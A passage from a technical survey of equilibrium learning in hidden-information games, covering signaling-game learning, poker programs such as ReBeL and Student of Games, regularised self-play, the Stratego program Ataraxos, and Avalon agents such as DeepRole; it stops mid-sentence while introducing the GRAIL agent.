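The pooling equilibrium of Exposing depends on player 2's off-path belief after action 2. Both types take action 1, so player 2 learns nothing, keeps its belief of 0.5 and declines to guess. If player 2 guessed with probability $g$ after action 2, a deviating player 1 would earn $5g$, compared with 1 from action 1. Pooling is therefore an equilibrium only if $g$ is at most 0.2, which requires player 2 to assign type 1 a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 after action 2. If an unexpected action 2 made player 2 80% sure of either type, it would guess, and both types would switch to action 2.

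TISP's rule sets the belief to 0.5 after an action of probability zero, which supports pooling. That belief is reasonable in Exposing, where the types are equally likely and have equal reason to deviate. The pooling equilibrium would still fail Milchtaich's stricter test, because player 2 would guess if it were certain of the type.

In other games a uniform belief can be hard to justify. One example is the version of the entry game in which even a strong entrant loses money if the incumbent fights. If only 20% of entrants were strong, an incumbent that kept this prior after an unexpected entry would fight, so it would be an equilibrium for both types to stay out. Resetting the belief to 50% would make the incumbent accommodate instead, and both types would enter. The reset also discards evidence. If nine rounds had made player 2 99% sure of a type, one action it thought impossible would return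 its belief to 50%, and an opponent that knew the rule could take such an action deliberately to erase what player 2 had learned.

TISP-PG should rarely need the reset if its policies give every action positive probability, as the softmax policies in the proof do. The belief after a rare action then depends on the ratio of the small probabilities with which each type takes it. If type 1 takes action 2 by accident 1% of the time and type 2 does so 3% of the time, action 2 raises the belief in type 2 from 0.5 to 0.75, and player 2 guesses. In the version without the extra gradient term, both types took action 2 equally often, so the belief stayed at 0.5 and pooling was stable.

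### Learning without the extra term

Later papers do not seem to have re-examined the Exposing result, but some have studied learning in similar games. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) analyses games in which a sender with a private type chooses a signal and a receiver responds. The sender's gradient compares the payoffs of signals given the receiver's current replies, and has no term for how the sender's policy affects the receiver's beliefs. It therefore treats a change of policy as unobserved by the receiver, as equilibrium requires.

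Whether such learning converges depends on whether the equilibrium is strict, meaning that every type has a single best signal and the receiver has a single best reply to each signal. For equilibria in which the sender uses every signal, Sahitaj and colleagues prove that strictness is equivalent to a form of local stability, which guarantees that two standard families of learning methods converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium. In experiments on games with a single pooling equilibrium, where the theorem does not apply, all four methods they tested still converged in nearly every run.

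The result was different for a reputation game whose only equilibrium is mixed. In that equilibrium, an ordinary sender imitates an aggressive one with exactly the probability that leaves the receiver indifferent. Three of the methods, including PPO, never reached this equilibrium in 50 runs, even from nearby starting points. The fourth, optimistic mirror ascent, reached it every time. Optimistic methods use recent gradients to predict the next one, which can stop players from circling around an equilibrium. In a version with four types, optimistic mirror ascent took thousands of iterations to reach equilibrium from nearby starting points and did so in 82% of runs from random ones.

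These findings help explain the results in Exposing. With a belief of 0.5 after action 2, the pooling equilibrium is strict, so ordinary learning should settle there, and both methods without the extra term ended at or near it. The equilibrium worth 5 is mixed, so ordinary learning would probably miss it. An optimistic method might find it, but the reputation game, unlike Exposing, had no pooling equilibrium to compete with the mixed one.

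Backward training also makes it hard to learn how often player 2 has to guess. At a belief of 2/3 the probability has to be 0.8, which depends on the extra point for action 1 in the first round. But training for the second round ends before the first-round payoffs come into play, and player 2 is indifferent at this belief, so nothing in that training favours 0.8 over any other probability. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) reports a related limit in cheap-talk games, where Q-learning cannot sustain equilibria that need finely tuned mixing between messages with equal payoffs.

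PBE-CFR, the algorithm of Konicki and colleagues, avoids commitment because in each iteration it holds all beliefs fixed while it computes each player's regret, and only then changes the strategies and recomputes the beliefs. After an action that the current strategies exclude, it spreads the belief evenly over only the most plausible positions, whereas TISP spreads it over all types. PBE-CFR's convergence proof covers only two-player zero-sum games, but on about 2,000 general-sum games, the largest gain available from changing a single decision averaged less than 0.01 after 5,000 iterations, with payoffs on the order of 10. Unlike the rewards reported for Exposing, this measure would reveal a policy that works only as a public commitment. The disadvantage is that PBE-CFR has to work through the entire game tree, which TISP avoids by learning from sampled rounds.

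## Two-player zero-sum games: poker

In poker, a player's hand is its type. The shuffle serves as Harsanyi's lottery, the deck's composition determines the common prior, and each player sees only its own cards. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, because one player wins what the other loses.

Zero-sum games avoid the difficulty that commitment caused in Exposing. A player who announces its strategy in advance can guarantee itself exactly what it gets in equilibrium:

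$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

where $u$ is player 1's average payoff. An equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees the value of the game against any opponent, and a player can safely use its part of one equilibrium while the opponent uses its part of another. The usual measure of success is exploitability, the average amount that best responses win against the two players' strategies beyond the value of the game. It is zero only in equilibrium.

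The standard way to compute such strategies is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). It applies regret matching, the rule behind TISP-CFR, separately at each information set, and weights payoffs by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. The average strategy over $T$ iterations approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. CFR already runs on any finite Bayesian game with a common prior, because Harsanyi's lottery turns the game into an ordinary game tree. Zhang, Imani and Lan (2024), in *Modeling Other Players with Bayesian Beliefs for Games with Incomplete Information*, nevertheless present a version called Bayesian-CFR on the ground that earlier regret methods did not cover Bayesian games. Their version adds a way to estimate the types from observed play.

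Plain CFR works through the whole game tree, which is far too large in full-scale poker. A program can instead search a few moves ahead and use a neural network to estimate the value of the resulting positions, as chess and Go programs do. In poker, however, the cards and the bets do not determine a position's value.

### What a hand is worth after a bet

A simplified form of Kuhn poker, a standard test game, shows why. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 can then check or bet another chip. If player 1 checks, the higher card wins the pot. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose one chip, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins.

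Most of the decisions are easy. Player 1 bets with a king and checks with a queen, because betting with a queen would only make a jack fold and a king call. Player 2 folds a jack and calls with a king. The remaining decisions are how often player 1 should bluff by betting with a jack and how often player 2 should call with a queen.

Let $\beta$ be the probability that player 1 bets when it has a jack. If player 2 has a queen and sees a bet, the probability that player 1 has the jack is $\beta/(1+\beta)$. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, so calling beats folding when this probability exceeds 1/4, that is, when $\beta$ exceeds 1/3.

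| Bluffing rate $\beta$ | Chance that a queen faces a jack | Best reply with a queen | Queen's value to player 2 | Jack's value to player 1 after betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/6 | Fold | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | Either | −1 | −2 to −0.5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | Call | 0 | −2 |

The values differ between rows even though the bet and the cards are the same. Player 2's queen is worth more when player 1 bluffs more often. Player 1 knows its own card, but the value of its jack still depends on the distribution of hands it would have bet with, because player 2 responds to that distribution.

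Player 2's hand distribution matters too. In a longer game, player 2's earlier actions might have made a queen three times as likely as a king. A rare bluff with a jack would then be worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, instead of −0.5. A value network therefore needs the public belief state as input, which consists of the public events and both players' hand distributions.

In equilibrium, player 1 bluffs with a third of its jacks and player 2 calls with a third of its queens. Betting with a jack then loses one chip on average, the same as checking, and player 1 wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand overall.

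### ReBeL

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduces ReBeL, a poker program built on this idea. The paper's motivating example is a game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On its turn, a player announces how likely it would be to take each action with each card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's real card. Everyone can then update the probabilities of both hands by Bayes' rule. The modified game has no private information. Its state includes 104 probabilities, one per card for each player, and a move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action.

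This is the coordinator's construction from cooperative games, with randomised prescriptions and two opposed players. ReBeL trains its value network by playing the new game against itself:

1. Start from a public belief state and build a tree of the next few moves.
2. Run $T$ iterations of CFR on the tree. In each iteration, compute the beliefs that the current strategies produce at the end of the tree, and ask the network for the value of every possible hand there.
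3. Average the values at the root over all iterations, and add them to the network's training data.
4. Pick an iteration at random, follow its strategies to the end of the tree with some random exploration by one player, and repeat from the public belief state reached there until the game ends.

A second network can supply starting strategies for the search so that it needs fewer iterations. Brown and colleagues prove that, for an idealised value function that returns its latest sample exactly, the error in the values shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for every public belief state that play could reach, where $T$ is the number of search iterations.

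In the three-card game, suppose that the search covers only player 1's move. When the current bluffing rate is above 1/3, the network's value for a bet with a jack is −2, and the regret update lowers the rate. When the rate is below 1/3, the value is −0.5, and the update raises it. The average rate settles at 1/3. The current rate has to be above 1/3 in one iteration out of three for the average value of bluffing to be −1, the same as checking.

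This matters when ReBeL plays a real opponent, who does not announce a strategy. Without the opponent's strategy, ReBeL does not know the current public belief, which it needs to start its search. In what researchers call unsafe search, ReBeL assumes that the opponent plays the average strategy from the previous search. But at a bluffing rate of 1/3, folding and calling with a queen are equally good, so the search could recommend always folding. An opponent who expected this would exploit it by bluffing with every jack.

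ReBeL instead runs the same search it used in training, picks one iteration at random and assumes that both players follow that iteration's strategies. In the three-card game, when player 2 holds the queen, it will assume a high bluffing rate and call one time in three, and otherwise it will fold. Each search leads to either a call or a fold, but picking the iteration at random produces the equilibrium calling rate. Brown and colleagues prove that this rule gives an approximate Nash equilibrium on average, and that the approximation improves as the network becomes more accurate.

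ReBeL played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with bets of any size, though ReBeL itself chose from at most nine actions at a time. Over 7,500 hands, it beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard deviation of 69. It also beat two former champion programs, Slumbot by 45 thousandths and BabyTartanian8 by 9. In a shortened version of hold'em, it was as exploitable as the strategy from about 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. A network trained on random beliefs, instead of beliefs from self-play, learned nothing useful.

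In Liar's Dice, players roll dice in secret and make increasingly high claims about all the dice until one challenges the other. In three small versions, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.015, 0.024 and 0.017, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for CFR on the complete game. Using a network makes ReBeL somewhat less accurate than CFR in games small enough to compute in full, but ReBeL can also play games that are too large for that.

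*Student of Games*, by Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), changed both the search and the safeguard. Its search tree grows towards the continuations that look most relevant, which lets the same algorithm play chess and Go. As a safeguard, it stores the payoff the opponent could expect with each possible hand under the previous solution, and looks for a new strategy that raises none of these payoffs. In the three-card game, the payoffs when player 1 bets are −1 with a jack and 7/6 with a king. If player 2 called with a queen less than a third of the time, player 1 would get more with a jack, and if player 2 called more often than that, player 1 would get more with a king. Player 2 must therefore call with a queen exactly a third of the time, which is the equilibrium rate. The program can also search more deeply in play than in training.

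Student of Games beat Slumbot by 0.007 big blinds per hand and won 55% of its games against the best program for the board game Scotland Yard. It was weaker than the specialised program AlphaZero at chess and Go. Like ReBeL, it has to list every hand a player might hold.

### Solving the public belief game is not enough

The game with the referee has the same value as the original, but an equilibrium of it may contain a strategy that is bad in the original, even though Brown and colleagues call the two games "strategically identical". Sokota and colleagues, whose coin game introduced backward dependence, call this the non-correspondence problem.

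In a variant of rock-paper-scissors from Brown and colleagues' paper, the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. Rock beats scissors for 2 points, scissors beats paper for 2, and paper beats rock for 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. Every action then earns 0 on average. Rock, for example, loses 1 point to paper with probability 0.4 and wins 2 points against scissors with probability 0.2, for an average of −0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.

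In the public belief version, player 1 announces its probabilities before player 2 chooses. Player 1 announces (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), because any other probabilities would let player 2 win on average. Player 2 then earns 0 on average whatever it does, so it could always choose paper. Player 1 could not punish this, because it has already announced its strategy. These strategies are an equilibrium of the public belief game, but in the original game, an opponent who learned that player 2 always chose paper would choose scissors and win 2 points every time.

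Cooperative games do not have this problem. If one team member's strategy has several best replies, they all give the team the same payoff, so it does not matter which one the partner picks. In a zero-sum game, the second player's reply must also remove the first player's incentive to change strategy. In the three-card game, player 2 does this by calling with a third of its queens, so that player 1 gains nothing by bluffing more or less often. If player 2 always folded its queens, player 1 could raise its average winnings from 1/18 to 1/6 of a chip by bluffing with every jack. If player 2 always called with them, player 1 could also win 1/6 by never bluffing.

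Sokota and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.1 that a Nash equilibrium of the public belief game may correspond to maximally exploitable strategies in the original game. Their proof uses a version of matching pennies that the red player secretly makes either fair or rigged. The blue player then opts out, for a payoff of 0, or chooses heads or tails. If the game is rigged, red wins 1 whenever blue takes part. If it is fair, red also chooses heads or tails without seeing blue's choice, and blue wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't.

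When strategies are public, red can announce a fair game and always choose heads, while blue chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Neither player gains by changing strategy, because blue would opt out of a rigged game, and red would see if blue favoured one side of the coin and choose the other. But when strategies are secret, red can rig the game and win 1 every time against blue's strategy, and blue can win 1 every time against red's strategy by choosing heads. Each player's strategy can therefore lose the maximum possible amount.

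### Making the equilibrium unique

The problem arises because player 2 has several equally good replies, but only some belong to an equilibrium of the original game. Sokota and colleagues remove the ties by changing the payoffs slightly, so that every subgame (the rest of the game from a given public belief state) has exactly one equilibrium.

The change is a penalty for straying from a fixed reference policy $\rho$. Player 1 maximises, and player 2 minimises,

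$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t} R(h_t, a_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{t:\,\text{player 1 acts}} \text{KL}(\pi(h_t) \,\|\, \rho(h_t)) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t:\,\text{player 2 acts}} \text{KL}(\pi(h_t) \,\|\, \rho(h_t)) \Big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward to player 1, $\pi(h_t)$ contains the acting player's action probabilities given what it has seen and done, and $\alpha > 0$ weights the penalty. Every action must have positive probability under $\rho$. If $\rho$ gives all actions equal probability, the penalty is equivalent to a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of $\pi(h_t)$, which is largest when the player randomises evenly.

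With this penalty, a player who is indifferent between two actions has a single best way to mix them. In equilibrium both players give every action some probability, so play can reach every position, and each player has exactly one best reply to the other. The equilibrium is therefore unique. If a zero-sum game had two equilibria, strategies from one would also be best replies to strategies from the other, so some player would have two best replies to the same strategy.

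By Theorem 5.3, if an objective guarantees a unique equilibrium in every subgame, then an equilibrium of the public belief game under that objective corresponds to the equilibrium of the original game under the same objective. The proof works forward from the first move. The first player's announced probabilities must belong to an equilibrium of the original game, because the two games have the same value. The rest of that equilibrium must also be an equilibrium of the subgame that follows. Since that subgame has only one equilibrium, solving it separately gives the right continuation, and the same argument applies at the next move.

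The players now solve a slightly different game, but the damage is limited. According to Proposition 5.13, the exploitability of the resulting strategies in the original game, with its original payoffs, is at most

$$\alpha\, T\, |\log \varepsilon|.$$

$T$ is now the maximum number of moves in the game, $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on the probability that $\rho$ assigns to any action, and the logarithm is natural. The formula follows because the players can incur a penalty of at most $\alpha |\log \varepsilon|$ at each move.

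In the doubled game of rock-paper-scissors, $T = 2$. If $\rho$ is uniform, $\varepsilon = 1/3$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound is 0.1 × 2 × 1.099 = 0.22. In the actual equilibrium with this penalty, both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of about 0.413, 0.386 and 0.201. Against these probabilities, rock earns 0.017, paper 0.010 and scissors −0.055. Together with the entropy bonus, these small differences determine exactly how player 2 should mix its actions, which the original equilibrium did not. A best response wins only 0.017 per game, far below the bound.

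The guarantee is less useful for longer games. With 50 moves and nine equally likely actions under $\rho$, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.001 to guarantee an exploitability of 0.1.

Sokota and colleagues also prove that if the penalty is continuous, the equilibrium strategy changes continuously with the public belief, which should make the strategy easier for a neural network to learn. The strategy can still change very steeply. In Alice and Bob's game, with Alice's bonus at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.01, Bob's beliefs after her two choices would differ by only about 0.003, but his probability of choosing U would have to differ by about 0.2.

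The experiments covered the doubled game of rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker, using tables instead of neural networks. In rock-paper-scissors without a penalty, the learned strategies approached an equilibrium of the public belief game, but their exploitability in the original game stayed high. With a constant penalty, exploitability settled at a low but positive level. When the researchers gradually reduced the penalty during learning, exploitability went to zero. The results for the original Kuhn poker game followed the same pattern.

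### What the older safeguards cost

ReBeL and Student of Games already had methods for choosing the right reply among equally good ones, but Sokota and colleagues argue that both methods have substantial disadvantages.

ReBeL's random choice of iteration works only with a search method that minimises regret. The program must run the same number of iterations in play as in training, so it cannot use extra time to search longer. It must also keep to the strategy it found until the end of the tree it searched, without planning again after each move. A tiny change in the public belief can switch its strategy completely, just as the queen's reply switches at a bluffing rate of 1/3.

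Student of Games uses constraints that allow more flexible search, but it has to estimate the opponent's expected payoffs separately from self-play. Small errors in these estimates can change the strategy greatly. Brown and colleagues had also criticized earlier constraints of this kind, which complicated search and weakened play so much that no competitive program had used them fully.

A search with a penalty needs neither safeguard. It can use any method that finds the equilibrium, plan again after each move and run for as long as time allows, but the penalty introduces some bias. Sokota and colleagues left a large-scale comparison with ReBeL and Student of Games to future work, so their experiments support the theory but do not show that the method plays better poker. The method would still need a public belief state as input.

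### Learning without a public belief

The same penalty can stabilise learning in the original game, where each player's policy depends only on what that player has seen and done. Ordinary self-play often fails there because the players' strategies can keep cycling, as they did in the broadcast game.

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) is a policy gradient method that damps these cycles. At each step it changes the policy from $\pi_t$ to

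$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t),$$

where $q(a)$ is the current estimate of the value of action $a$. The second term is the penalty from the previous section, and the third limits how far the policy can move in one step, with $\eta$ as the step size. Neither player announces a strategy, so the non-correspondence problem does not arise.

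Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that, like MMD, standard methods such as PPO maximise reward, encourage randomness and limit the size of each update. Researchers had usually reported PPO as a weak baseline in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspected poor tuning, especially because MMD had worked best with more entropy regularisation than is usual in single-agent problems.

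To test this, they wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five games: a version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states. They compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Three were ordinary policy gradient methods (MMD, PPO and the related PPG). Three others adapted classical game-solving algorithms, including CFR, to neural networks. The last, R-NaD, was a policy gradient method designed for games.

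The three ordinary methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four outperformed them. R-NaD and one of the adapted methods matched them in some games but usually did worse. Two of the researchers had helped develop MMD, and the team invites readers to scrutinise its tuning. The team also tested only one algorithm of each classical kind and stopped each run after 10 million steps, when the algorithms were probably still improving.

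The experiment shows that well-tuned policy gradients can reach low exploitability without a public belief as input. It does not show whether adding one would help, because none of the seven algorithms takes one. Theory had also begun to support the use of policy gradients without a public belief. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method in self-play approaches a regularised equilibrium in these games. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which is not necessarily the last.

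### Stratego

Some games have too many possible hidden states for an explicit public belief, because no network could take a probability for each state as input. A player in Texas hold'em can have only 1,326 different hands, but Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, has more than $10^{33}$ possible configurations.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. It learns through self-play with two networks, one that arranges the pieces and one that moves them. Neither receives a public belief. Training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then gradually reduces both. Reducing the regularisation too quickly brought rapid early gains, but the policy then stopped randomising enough, which limited further learning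 and often made it easy to exploit. Reducing it too slowly left the program weak.

Ataraxos does use beliefs when it chooses a move in a real game. After self-play ends, a separate network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player can see. This is easy to train because the simulator knows the true pieces. During a game, the program then does the following:

1. It samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network.
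2. For each candidate move, it plays out the next moves from these arrangements, using its own policy for both sides, and averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches.
3. It makes one more MMD update to its policy for the current decision, using these averages as the values of the moves, and samples a move from the result.

The belief is one player's private estimate, given everything that player knows, and the program only has to sample from it, not list all the possibilities. The update in step 3 has two penalties that keep the new policy close to the trained one and to the reference policy, so the program continues to randomise, whereas unsafe search jumps straight to a best reply. However, the belief network assumes that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would. To make it more reliable against people, the researchers used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network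 during training.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. The main training run took one week on 16 GPUs, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. An earlier industrial project used about 500 times as much computing to train its system, which did not reach the level of top human players. Versions of Ataraxos also set records in Hanabi with two to five players.

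These results are strong evidence about playing strength but weaker evidence about exploitability. ReBeL's strategy provably approaches equilibrium as its network and search improve. For Ataraxos, the researchers do not report a measure of exploitability in Stratego, and one person's failure to find a weakness in 20 games does not show that none exists.

Belief-free training has since also succeeded in another large game, Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer through self-play with plain policy gradients and a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder.

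## Hidden roles among more than two players: Avalon

In hidden-role games such as Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon, players are secretly assigned to two teams at random. Most of them have to work out who is on their side, whereas in two-player poker each player knows that the other is an opponent. A player's role is its type. It determines which team the player wants to win, what the player knows about the others and, in part, what the player can do.

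### Sixty ways to deal five roles

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, present DeepRole, a program for five-player Avalon. The game has these rules:

- Three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies know each other. One member of the Resistance, Merlin, also knows who the spies are. One of the spies is the Assassin.
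- In each round, a player proposes two or three people for a mission, and everyone votes openly. If the majority rejects the proposal, the next player makes one. Five rejections in a round give the spies the win.
- The people on the mission secretly vote for success or failure. Resistance members must vote for success, but spies may choose. One vote for failure makes the mission fail. Everyone learns how many such votes there were, but not who cast them.
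- Three failed missions win the game for the spies. After three successful ones, the Assassin guesses who Merlin is. The spies win if the guess is right, and otherwise the Resistance wins.

Merlin therefore has to steer the team without showing why.

There are 10 possible pairs of spies, 2 choices of Assassin within each pair and 3 choices of Merlin among the rest, which makes 60 equally likely assignments of roles. An ordinary Resistance member knows only its own role, so it starts with 24 possible assignments. A spy starts with 3, one for each player who could be Merlin.

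Suppose players 1 and 2 go on the first mission and one of them votes for failure. Assume that a spy on a mission votes for failure with probability 0.7, independently of any partner. An observer who knows nobody's role would update their beliefs as follows.

| Who the spies are | Number of pairs | Chance of exactly one failure vote | New belief in each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither 1 nor 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
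| One of 1 and 2, and one other player | 6 | 0.7 | 0.152 |
| Both 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | 0.091 |

The chance of being a spy rises from 40% to 55% for players 1 and 2 and falls to 30% for the others. Logic alone rules out the pairs in the top row, which account for 18 of the 60 assignments. The other figures depend on how the spies play.

Now players 3 and 4 go on the second mission, and again one failure vote appears. Each mission must have contained exactly one spy, so four possible pairs of spies remain, all equally likely. Player 5 is certainly loyal, and each other player has a 50% chance of being a spy. The belief has to be a distribution over whole role assignments, as in Albrecht's correlated posterior, because treating the four 50% chances as independent would put three quarters of the probability on impossible combinations, such as four spies or none.

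### DeepRole

DeepRole keeps a public belief over all 60 assignments. For an assignment $\rho$ and a public history $h$,

$$b(\rho \mid h) \;\propto\; b(\rho)\,\big(1 - \mathbb{1}[h \text{ rules out } \rho]\big) \prod_i \pi_i\big(I_i(h,\rho)\big).$$

Here $b(\rho)$ is the prior, $I_i(h,\rho)$ is what player $i$ would know if $\rho$ were true, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that player $i$'s strategy, given that knowledge, would produce player $i$'s part of the history. The middle factor is 0 for impossible assignments and 1 for others.

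Without that factor, the formula would go wrong because it handles each player separately. If players 3 and 4 are the spies, players 1 and 2 are loyal and vote for success with probability 1. The product is then 1, higher than the 0.7 for pairs that could have caused the failure. In the example, the three impossible pairs would together receive 39% of the belief after the first mission.

DeepRole chooses a move by running CFR from the current belief, as the poker programs do. Those programs use a tree of public actions, but Avalon's mission votes are secret, so DeepRole's tree branches on what everyone observes, such as the number of failure votes. For each assignment of roles, the program deduces who must have voted for failure. The search ends at the next proposal, where a neural network estimates the values.

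There are 45 networks, one for each combination of successful missions so far (0 to 2), failed missions (0 to 2) and proposal number (1 to 5). Each takes the belief and the identity of the proposer, and outputs the Resistance's chance of winning under each assignment. A fixed calculation converts these chances into values for each player, one for each thing that player might know. When Serrino and colleagues removed this structure, the networks needed more data and made larger errors.

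Training runs backwards from the end of the game, as in TISP. For each network, the program solves 120,000 situations with randomly chosen beliefs, using the networks already trained for later stages. Random beliefs did not work for ReBeL in hold'em, but they may be adequate here because a belief over 60 assignments has far fewer dimensions than beliefs over two players' poker hands.

In simulations, when at least two of the first four players were DeepRole, adding DeepRole as the fifth always worked better than adding any of the five other programs. Serrino and colleagues also ran games with people on a popular Avalon website. The table shows how often the added player's team won.

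| Added player | With four DeepRole players | With four people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 46.9% | 60.0% |
| A person | 38.8% | 48.1% |

DeepRole had never trained on human games, and it did not send or read chat messages. Its 12-point advantage in games with four people is about twice the standard error, because there were only 80 such games. The result with four DeepRole players is much more reliable because it comes from thousands of games.

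### What the extra players take away

Serrino and colleagues relied on experiments because the theory behind two-player poker programs does not apply to Avalon. With more than two players, CFR may not converge to an equilibrium, and reaching one would guarantee much less than in a two-player zero-sum game.

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-player game in which one equilibrium is worse for the team than another. One of the five, picked secretly at random, is the adversary. All five choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the other four win if all five choices match. If everyone chooses at random, the team wins 1 time in 16, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. There is also an equilibrium in which every team member chooses 0 and the adversary chooses 1. The team then never wins, and no member can change that by switching to 1 alone.

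Equilibria of the same game can therefore have different values, which is impossible in two-player zero-sum games. Playing an equilibrium strategy also doesn't guarantee a player that equilibrium's value if the others play differently. A team member who chooses at random expects to win 1 time in 16, but never wins if the other four follow the second equilibrium.

Having several players on each side does not by itself remove the guarantees. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, study games between two known teams whose members can agree on a plan in advance. They convert such a game into an equivalent two-player zero-sum "belief game", in which CFR converges again, although the new game may be exponentially larger. In Avalon, the members of the Resistance cannot plan together before play because they do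 not yet know they are teammates, and the spies will hear any plan they discuss in public later.

### Equilibrium when teammates are strangers

For games like Avalon, Carminati and colleagues proposed the hidden-role equilibrium in 2023. They split every player into two, one who acts if the player is loyal and one who acts if the player is a spy. All the loyal halves form one team and all the spy halves form the other. The teams are now fixed, but an observer who sees player 3 act cannot tell which half is acting. A hidden-role equilibrium is a joint strategy $x$ for the loyal halves that achieves

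$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y),$$

where $y$ is the spies' joint strategy and $u$ is the loyal team's average payoff. The loyal team also chooses how much the players will communicate and in what form. The spies know the whole plan and choose the best reply.

This definition requires the best joint strategy, so it excludes the equilibrium in which the team always loses. It also rules out any secret shared between teammates before the game, because players have not yet received their roles.

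Unlike in poker, the order in which the teams commit to their strategies matters. If the spies had to commit first, the loyal team could then agree on a long random passphrase for every loyal player to announce at the start. The spies could not announce it too, because their strategy would already be fixed. Carminati and colleagues prove that, with private communication, the game is worth as much to the loyal team when the spies commit first as it would be if all roles were public.

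The value also depends on which communication channels the players have. In the matching game, public discussion does not help the team, because the adversary can pretend to be loyal, listen to everything and then choose the less likely bit. With private channels, the team can win 1 time in 6. For example, a trusted mediator could draw one of 12 patterns at random and privately tell each player what to choose. The patterns are all 0, all 1, or all the same except for one player. An adversary who receives a 0 faces six equally likely cases. In four of them, another player has the odd bit, so the team has already lost. In the other two, everyone else has 0 or everyone else has 1, and the adversary can spoil only one of these.

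The players can replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol if loyal players are a majority. This reduces the search for an equilibrium to a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and the spies. The mediator must allow for false reports, but a spy can report only what a loyal player might have observed, since anything else would expose it. For a fixed number of players, a computer can solve this game in polynomial time if the spies are a minority and act as a single player. With only public communication, which is how people usually play around a table, the problem is NP-hard, and Carminati and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can solve it in finite time.

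Carminati and colleagues used the reduction to calculate exact values for Avalon. The table gives the Resistance's chance of winning with five players.

| Special roles | Resistance wins |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Merlin sees both spies | 66.7% |
| Merlin sees one spy | 41.0% |
| Merlin sees neither spy | 27.8% |

If Merlin were useless, the spies would guess Merlin correctly a third of the time, which would reduce the loyal players' win rate from 30% to 20%. The last row is higher than 20% because even an uninformed Merlin has a unique card, which gives the loyal players something to coordinate on.

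A smaller game isolates this effect. Two loyal players and one spy elect a winner, and the loyal side wins if the elected player is loyal. If the two loyal role cards are identical, the loyal side wins at most two thirds of the time. If one loyal card is marked A and the other B, each player announces a letter. The spy has to copy one of the loyal players, so the player whose letter nobody else announced is loyal, and the loyal side can always win by electing that player.

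The Resistance won 34.4% of games among five DeepRole players and 40.3% of games among people, who could talk in public. Under nearly the same rules, its equilibrium win rate is 66.7%. Part of the gap exists because neither group had private channels, and part may come from imperfect play. The published figures are not enough to separate the two causes.

### A language model with a separate belief

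Language models can join the conversation that DeepRole ignored, but earlier ones reasoned poorly about roles. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) tested models on a case in which two missions that shared no players had both failed. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to conclude that the fifth player must be loyal, but larger models succeeded.

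Rahimirad and colleagues therefore moved the belief out of the language model. Their agent, GRAIL, plays on the Resistance side in a six-player version with two spies and no Merlin. It works as follows:

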